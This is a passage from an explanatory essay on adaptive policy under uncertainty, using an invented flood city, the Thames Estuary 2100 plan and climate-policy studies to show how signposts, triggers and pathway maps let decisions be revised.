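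But planners seldom need an exact answer. The barrier is worth building once the chance of the loss exceeds 40 per cent, so evidence that raises the chance from 30 to 60 per cent would change the decision even if the question is never settled. Delay can also help when planners learn nothing. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* says that waiting makes sense if the decision will be better informed or if the action will become more beneficial, for example because equipment gets cheaper. It adds that delay often reduces the total benefit and can miss the best moment to act.

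### Waiting without agreed odds

Both invented cases used probabilities, which the council may not have. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* studies the same questions using the worst-case rule. It reports results similar to those in earlier work, but with important quantitative differences. The two cases show how large the differences can be:

| Rule | Road, no learning | Road, with learning | Site, no learning | Site, with learning |
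|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 5 km | 3.3 km | Sell | Keep |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 5 km | 5 km | Keep | Keep |
| Lowest maximum regret | 5 km | 2.9 km | Tie | Keep |

Under the worst-case rule, learning has no effect on either first step. The worst case for the road is the government requiring all 10 kilometres, and for the site it is the loss occurring. Learning saves money mainly by letting the city avoid unnecessary work when the news is good, and that saving doesn't count under the worst-case rule. Under the regret rule, learning moves each decision in the same direction as it does when the city uses probabilities. A council using the worst-case rule and one using the regret rule can therefore disagree about whether to wait, even if they expect the same evidence on the same date.

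Recent climate results don't settle how much learning matters either. Gasser and colleagues expect learning to have little effect on their 2030 carbon price unless it is very fast, but they don't include it in their model. In that model, emissions before 2030 affect the harm from later emissions, so by Webster's condition learning could change the price. Finding out by how much would require a calculation that includes learning.

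## Writing a policy that can be revised

Suppose the flood city chooses medium works. The engineers' cost figures assume the best later correction, but a different council will have to make it. By then there may be houses on the barrier site, and nobody may remember which gauge reading was supposed to prompt a decision. The present council can reduce these risks by writing the later corrections into the policy it adopts.

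Governments also have to start climate policy before they know enough, and adjust it later. Parson and Karwat (2011) argue in *Sequential climate change policy* that part of today's task is to make those adjustments possible.

### What to write down

A revisable policy needs six parts. A signpost is a quantity that somebody monitors, and a trigger is the signpost value at which a prepared policy change begins.

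| Part | The flood city's version |
|---|---|
| Immediate actions | Build medium works |
| Actions that keep options open | Keep the barrier site free, and lay foundations that could carry higher walls |
| Signposts | The height of the sea and the speed at which it is rising |
| Triggers | The readings at which the city starts the next works |
| Prepared responses | Designs, permits and a funding plan for higher walls and for the barrier |
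| Review body | A flood board that must report every five years, and whenever a reading passes a trigger |

Walker (2014), in *Adapt or Perish*, describes a procedure for drawing up such a policy, which he and his colleagues first outlined in 2001. They now call it Dynamic Adaptive Planning, and it has five steps:

1. Set the goals, the constraints and a definition of success.
2. Assemble a basic plan and list the conditions it needs in order to succeed.
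3. Look for ways in which those conditions could fail, and add actions to protect the plan.
4. Choose the signposts and triggers.
5. Prepare the responses.

Most of the signposts come from the list in the second step. For example, medium works might succeed only if the sea rises slowly, the ground doesn't sink and the national government pays half the cost of any higher walls. The city then has three conditions to monitor, and tide gauges cover only the sea's rise.

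Some of the protective actions in the third step reduce harm from likely problems, and others guard against uncertain ones. Planners can also take advantage of opportunities or try to influence outside events, for example by lobbying for a national flood fund.

The prepared responses vary in how much they change the plan. The city might keep the basic plan and repair a low stretch of wall, or it might adjust the plan by building higher walls. If an ice sheet began to collapse and the plan's assumptions no longer held, the city would have to reassess the whole policy. Walker points out that the planners would still have what they learned the first time.

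### Drawing a pathways map

Walker's procedure protects one basic plan. Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, a related method that Haasnoot and colleagues published in 2013, sets out several possible sequences of actions and leaves the choice between them open. Curran, Wreford and Logan (2023), in *Decision-making in our uncertain world*, a guide for planners in New Zealand, explain how to draw the sequences as something like a metro map:

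1. Draw a horizontal axis for the uncertain condition, such as sea-level rise.
2. Above it, draw a horizontal line for each action, ending at the level where that action stops being adequate.
3. Mark a trigger on each line, where people must decide on the next action, and an earlier signal, where they must start considering it.
4. Between the trigger and the end of each line, draw vertical lines to the actions that could come next.

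A pathway is any route through the map. In Curran and colleagues' example, a coastal area cannot tolerate a rise of 0.8 metres. The community has to decide what to do by the time the rise reaches 0.5 metres, to leave enough time for the work, and it might start discussing the options at 0.2 metres.

A map for the flood city would contain this information:

| Action | Adequate until the sea has risen by | What can follow it |
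|---|---|---|
| Medium works | 300 mm | Higher walls, harbour barrier or moving inland |
| Higher walls | 600 mm | Harbour barrier or moving inland |
| Harbour barrier | 1,200 mm | Moving inland |
| Moving inland | No limit | – |

If the city sells the barrier site, the planner has to erase the barrier's line and every vertical line that leads to it. The walls will protect the city as well as before until the sea has risen by 600 mm. After that, the only option left is to move inland. A cost table would not show this if none of its scenarios went above 600 mm.

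The axis measures sea level rather than time, so people who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can use the same map. They can add a time scale for each scenario. At 8 mm a year, the sea takes 75 years to rise 600 mm, and at 16 mm a year it takes about 37.

Curran and colleagues say the method works best with one uncertain condition that never reverses. Sea level comes close, but a river's flow can fall for ten years and then recover, so it might pass a trigger and lead planners to start work that turns out to be unnecessary. The map also doesn't rank the pathways, so planners still have to compare them by cost, regret or one of the other methods.

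Planners wrote a revisable policy for a flood scheme on New Zealand's Hutt River. They combined three shortlisted actions into six pathways, rejected one option because it cost too much in the short term, and presented two others to the community. The councils are to review the chosen option after ten years or when conditions reach a signal or trigger, whichever comes first. One possible trigger is how well residents are coping with repeated floods, since they may become unable to cope before the flood walls reach their capacity.

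### When to start the next works

Suppose the medium works can tolerate 300 mm of further sea-level rise and their replacement takes 15 years to build. The city has to start work when the sea has risen by

300 − 15 × (rate of rise in mm a year).

| Rate of rise | Rise at which work must start | Years until then | Years until the works are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm a year | 180 mm | 22.5 | 37.5 |
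| 16 mm a year | 60 mm | 3.75 | 18.75 |

The right trigger depends on the scenario, which the trigger was supposed to identify. With a 180 mm trigger, the city will finish the replacement seven and a half years too late if the sea rises at 16 mm a year. With a 60 mm trigger, it will finish 15 years too early if the sea rises at 8 mm a year. The city therefore has to monitor the rate as well as the level, and start work when the rise so far plus 15 times the current annual rate reaches 300 mm.

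Both rates are higher than recent ones in London. Hatchwell (2021), reporting on a review by England's Environment Agency, gives an average of 3.6 mm a year in the Thames estuary since 1990. But the sea there could rise by as much as 1.15 metres by 2100 in a high scenario, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). That would average more than 10 mm a year, even if the rise is counted from 1990.

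The new rule fails if sea-level rise is speeding up. Suppose the rate is 8 mm a year now and increases by half a millimetre every year. After ten years the sea has risen by 105 mm and is rising at 13 mm a year, so the city starts work. The sea passes 300 mm about 12 years later, nearly three years before the replacement is ready. To avoid this, the planner must allow for the expected acceleration, which means relying partly on a projection.

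The lead time also has to include the time needed to make the decision. If the council needs five years to choose and pay for the replacement, it has to begin when the sea has risen by 140 mm at the slower rate. At the faster rate the starting point is −20 mm, so the council should have begun more than a year ago.

Curran and colleagues suggest using a worst-case scenario to convert lead times into readings. This is cautious, but the city could end up building 15 years early. It can avoid some of that waste by completing designs and permits now, at a small part of the total cost. If these take up five years of the 15-year lead time, only ten years of construction remain, and the triggers move to 220 mm at the slower rate and 140 mm at the faster one.

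### Adaptive policies against fixed ones

*When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits* (Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes, RAND, 1996) compares an adaptive climate policy with two fixed ones. Under "Do-a-Little", the world makes no near-term emissions cuts. Under "Emissions-Stabilization", it returns emissions to about their 1990 level and holds them there until the mid-twenty-first century. The adaptive policy starts with cuts between those of the two fixed policies. If climate damage rises quickly enough, or the cost of cutting emissions falls quickly enough, it can then switch to cuts at least as fast as those under Emissions-Stabilization.

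*Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* tested an adaptive policy and two fixed policies in a linked model of the climate and the economy. The simulated futures ranged from very small to very large climate damage, and some included abrupt climate change or new technology that made emissions cuts much cheaper. Each fixed policy did well where its assumptions were right but could fail severely elsewhere. In these tests, the adaptive policy did significantly better on average than either fixed policy unless people could predict the future with about 95 per cent accuracy.

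Lempert and his colleagues say this success is unsurprising because the adaptive policy can correct its mistakes. Some of its advantage may also come from its moderate start, since both fixed policies start at an extreme. A fixed policy of moderate cuts would have been a harder test for the adaptive policy. Defenders of conventional analysis point out that governments revise their policies anyway. Lempert and Schlesinger reply that analysts should then study how to begin and manage a series of revisions, instead of calculating a single best path and replacing it every few years.

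*Adaptive mitigation strategies hedge against extreme climate futures* (Marangoni, Lamontagne and colleagues, 2021) compares adaptive rules with stronger fixed policies. A computer searched for the best fixed schedules of emissions cuts and the best adaptive rules, using five million runs of a climate-economy model for each type. A fixed schedule sets every cut in advance, while an adaptive rule sets the cut for each five-year period from the latest temperature and how much it has changed. Neither type could increase cuts by more than four percentage points a year.

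The search looked for good combinations of welfare, climate damage, the cost of cuts and warming above 2°C. One adaptive rule illustrates the gains:

- Compared with a fixed schedule that allowed the same average warming above 2°C, it had an even chance of lowering the peak cost of cuts by 0.1 per cent of GDP, and a one-in-four chance of lowering it by 0.7 per cent.
- Compared with a fixed schedule that cost the same on average, it reduced the chance of warming above 3°C by a quarter and the chance of warming above 4°C by half.

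Marangoni and colleagues then tested ten policies of each type under different assumptions about climate sensitivity and damage. For each policy, they estimated the damage cost that had only a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded. With a sensitive climate and severe damage, adapting reduced that cost by as much as 10 per cent of today's consumption. The gain was largest when there was little money for emissions cuts, because an adaptive policy saves the money for futures where it is needed. Adapting made almost no difference for policies that cut emissions as fast as possible or hardly at all, since new evidence doesn't change the size of those cuts.

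In the model, policymakers measure temperature perfectly and the climate has no natural variation, so the study probably overstates how well a real government could adapt.

In *Sensible climate policy in years of (still) uncertain climate sensitivity*, Romero-Wilcock and Wieners (2026) simulate an economy under five mixes of policy, with policymakers who either do or don't respond to new estimates of climate sensitivity. They conclude that adjusting policy to new estimates matters very little unless the true sensitivity is very high, and that the choice of policy instruments is vital. They also expect such adjustments to matter even less the longer climate policy remains inadequate.

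Both studies find that adapting is valuable if the climate is very sensitive. They differ over milder cases, where Marangoni and colleagues still found savings from avoiding unnecessary cuts. One possible explanation is that a government far behind on its cuts needs to speed up under almost any estimate of sensitivity, so new evidence rarely changes its next step, just as it doesn't for a government already cutting as fast as possible.

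### London's flood plan

The Environment Agency published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The plan covers the walls, embankments and gates that protect London from the tide, including the Thames Barrier, which closes during dangerously high tides. These defences benefit 1.42 million people, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The agency monitors ten indicators, such as sea level, river flow and the number of people on the floodplain. It reports on them every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten.

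The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management team 2100 programme* describes the phases. Until 2035, the agency maintains the existing defences and protects the land that later defences will need. Between 2035 and 2050, walls go up along the river, and in about 2040 the government has to decide what kind of major defence London will have at the end of the century.

The first full review, which the agency completed in 2023, changed two of the main deadlines:

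| Task | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the end-of-century defence | 2050 | 2040 |

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* adds that every option for replacing the Barrier will stay open until that choice is made.

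Monitoring contributed to the earlier upstream deadline, but it is hard to say how much. London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan expected, so there was no reason to change the 2070 date for replacing the Barrier. But the Barrier was closing more often, which suggested that the upstream walls might need raising before 2065. The Environment Agency's press release instead gave accelerating sea-level rise and new climate models as the reasons for the earlier deadline. The two accounts are compatible if the original plan already allowed for some acceleration. Even so, it is unclear whether the agency would have moved the date based on its own observations alone.

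The number of closures is a useful signpost because too many could cause the Barrier to fail. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that engineers can't maintain the Barrier properly if it closes too often, which makes it less reliable. With higher walls upstream, the agency can let more high tides through and close the Barrier less often. Average sea level alone would have suggested that the plan was on schedule.

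The deadlines are dates rather than gauge readings that start work automatically, which makes them easier for the owners of riverside walls to plan around. But each date depends on a projection, as the trigger for the flood city's walls did, so it is only as current as the last review. In August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page.

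### How revisable policies fail

A city can easily tell in advance if it will have too little warning, because the calculated trigger will be below the current reading, as it was for the council that needed five years to decide. Closer monitoring won't help, so the city has to shorten the construction time, arrange temporary protection or treat the next works as part of the first step.

Noisy readings can hide a change or produce a false alarm. Suppose the yearly average sea level typically varies by 30 mm around its trend, independently each year. With five years of readings, the typical error in the estimated rate is about 9.5 mm a year, which is more than the difference between the city's two scenarios. Ten years reduce it to about 3.3 mm a year. But if the sea is rising at 16 mm a year and the city hasn't prepared its designs, the city has to start building in less than four years.

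Lempert and Schlesinger report that adaptive climate policies still did well in most cases when they and their colleagues added natural climate variability to the model. They found that governments that begin with larger emissions cuts can wait for clearer evidence of damage before speeding up than governments that begin with smaller cuts. They also warn that yearly emissions are probably a poor signpost for climate policy, because in the short term they depend much more on factors such as economic growth. A signpost is too noisy if successive reviews keep reversing one another, or if every reading is consistent with every scenario.

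Reviews may also have no effect. When this happens, a reading usually passes its trigger and the council orders another study or raises the trigger. Curran and colleagues acknowledge that there is currently no way to make sure future decision-makers follow the plan. Parson and Karwat suggest that today's decision-makers can still influence later ones by changing their options, their knowledge, their costs and benefits, or the default procedure. For example, the flood city could pass a rule requiring its engineers to invite bids for the next works a year after a trigger unless the council votes to stop them. A later council could still refuse to go ahead, but it would have to do so openly.

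A default is less useful when the body that reviews the plan doesn't control the work. On the Thames, the owners of the upstream defences have to adapt them by 2050. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* gives the agency, the councils and the owners until 2030 to produce a joint plan for raising the defences. IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* puts the cost of the whole programme at £16 billion, and bringing a deadline forward by 15 years also means finding the money earlier.

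Options can disappear without anyone deciding to give them up. For example, a planning officer approves one small building on the barrier site, a permit expires, and the engineers who understood the design retire. By the time the city asks for a price, the barrier has become very expensive or impossible. To prevent this, the flood board could list the options, assign someone to each, and check every year that the city could still use them. The board should also be willing to drop some options. If the evidence points clearly to a slow rise, for example, the city should sell the barrier site.

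### Whether flexibility deters investors

A policy that the government can revise may discourage the investment it depends on. Suppose a company is considering building a factory for clean heating equipment that would cost 100 million. The factory will be worth 130 million if the carbon price stays where it is, but only 60 million if the government lowers it after a review. A company that cares only about the average result will build if it thinks the chance of a lower price is below about 43 per cent. If it thinks the chance is 50 per cent, it won't build, even if the government never lowers the price.

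Marangoni and colleagues can't show how large this effect is, because their model sets emissions cuts directly and omits the policies that would produce them. Curran and colleagues note a similar problem for property developers, because a plan without a fixed sequence of actions is hard to explain to them. They add that existing law may make such a plan hard to fund.

However, a fixed policy may be no more believable than a revisable one. If investors expect the next government to abandon a fixed carbon price once it becomes unpopular, they face the same risk, and they know less about what would cause the change. A published rule at least lets them estimate the risk. If the government will lower the price only after specified evidence that the climate is less sensitive to emissions, and the company puts the chance of that at 20 per cent, the factory is worth 116 million on average and the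 company builds it.

Central banks are the usual model for a revisable policy. They change interest rates often, but people still make loans that last decades because they know the bank's goals and roughly how it will react. Yohe (2007), in *Lessons for mitigation from the foundations of monetary policy*, looks to American monetary policy for guidance on climate policy. But a flood board might face only two or three triggers in a century, so it would have far fewer chances than a central bank to build a reputation through its decisions.

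The government can also limit the changes it can make. In the study by Marangoni and colleagues, a policy could not ease its emissions cuts until the world was carbon neutral, because spending on energy systems is a long-term commitment. The adaptive rules still did better than the fixed schedules. A similar restriction on the carbon price would protect the clean-heating factory, but not the owner of a coal plant. The government would also give up some of the savings available if the climate turned out to be less sensitive.

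The government can instead compensate existing investors. If it promised the company enough to make the factory worth 90 million after a price cut, the factory's average value at even odds would be 110 million and the company would build it. Taxpayers would pay 30 million if the price were cut.

A promise to give notice before any change is less restrictive, but notice takes up time that the city may need. The flood city cut the time it needs after a trigger from 15 years to ten by preparing its designs and permits in advance. If it then promises waterfront businesses five years' notice before construction starts, it needs 15 years again, and the triggers go back to 180 and 60 mm.
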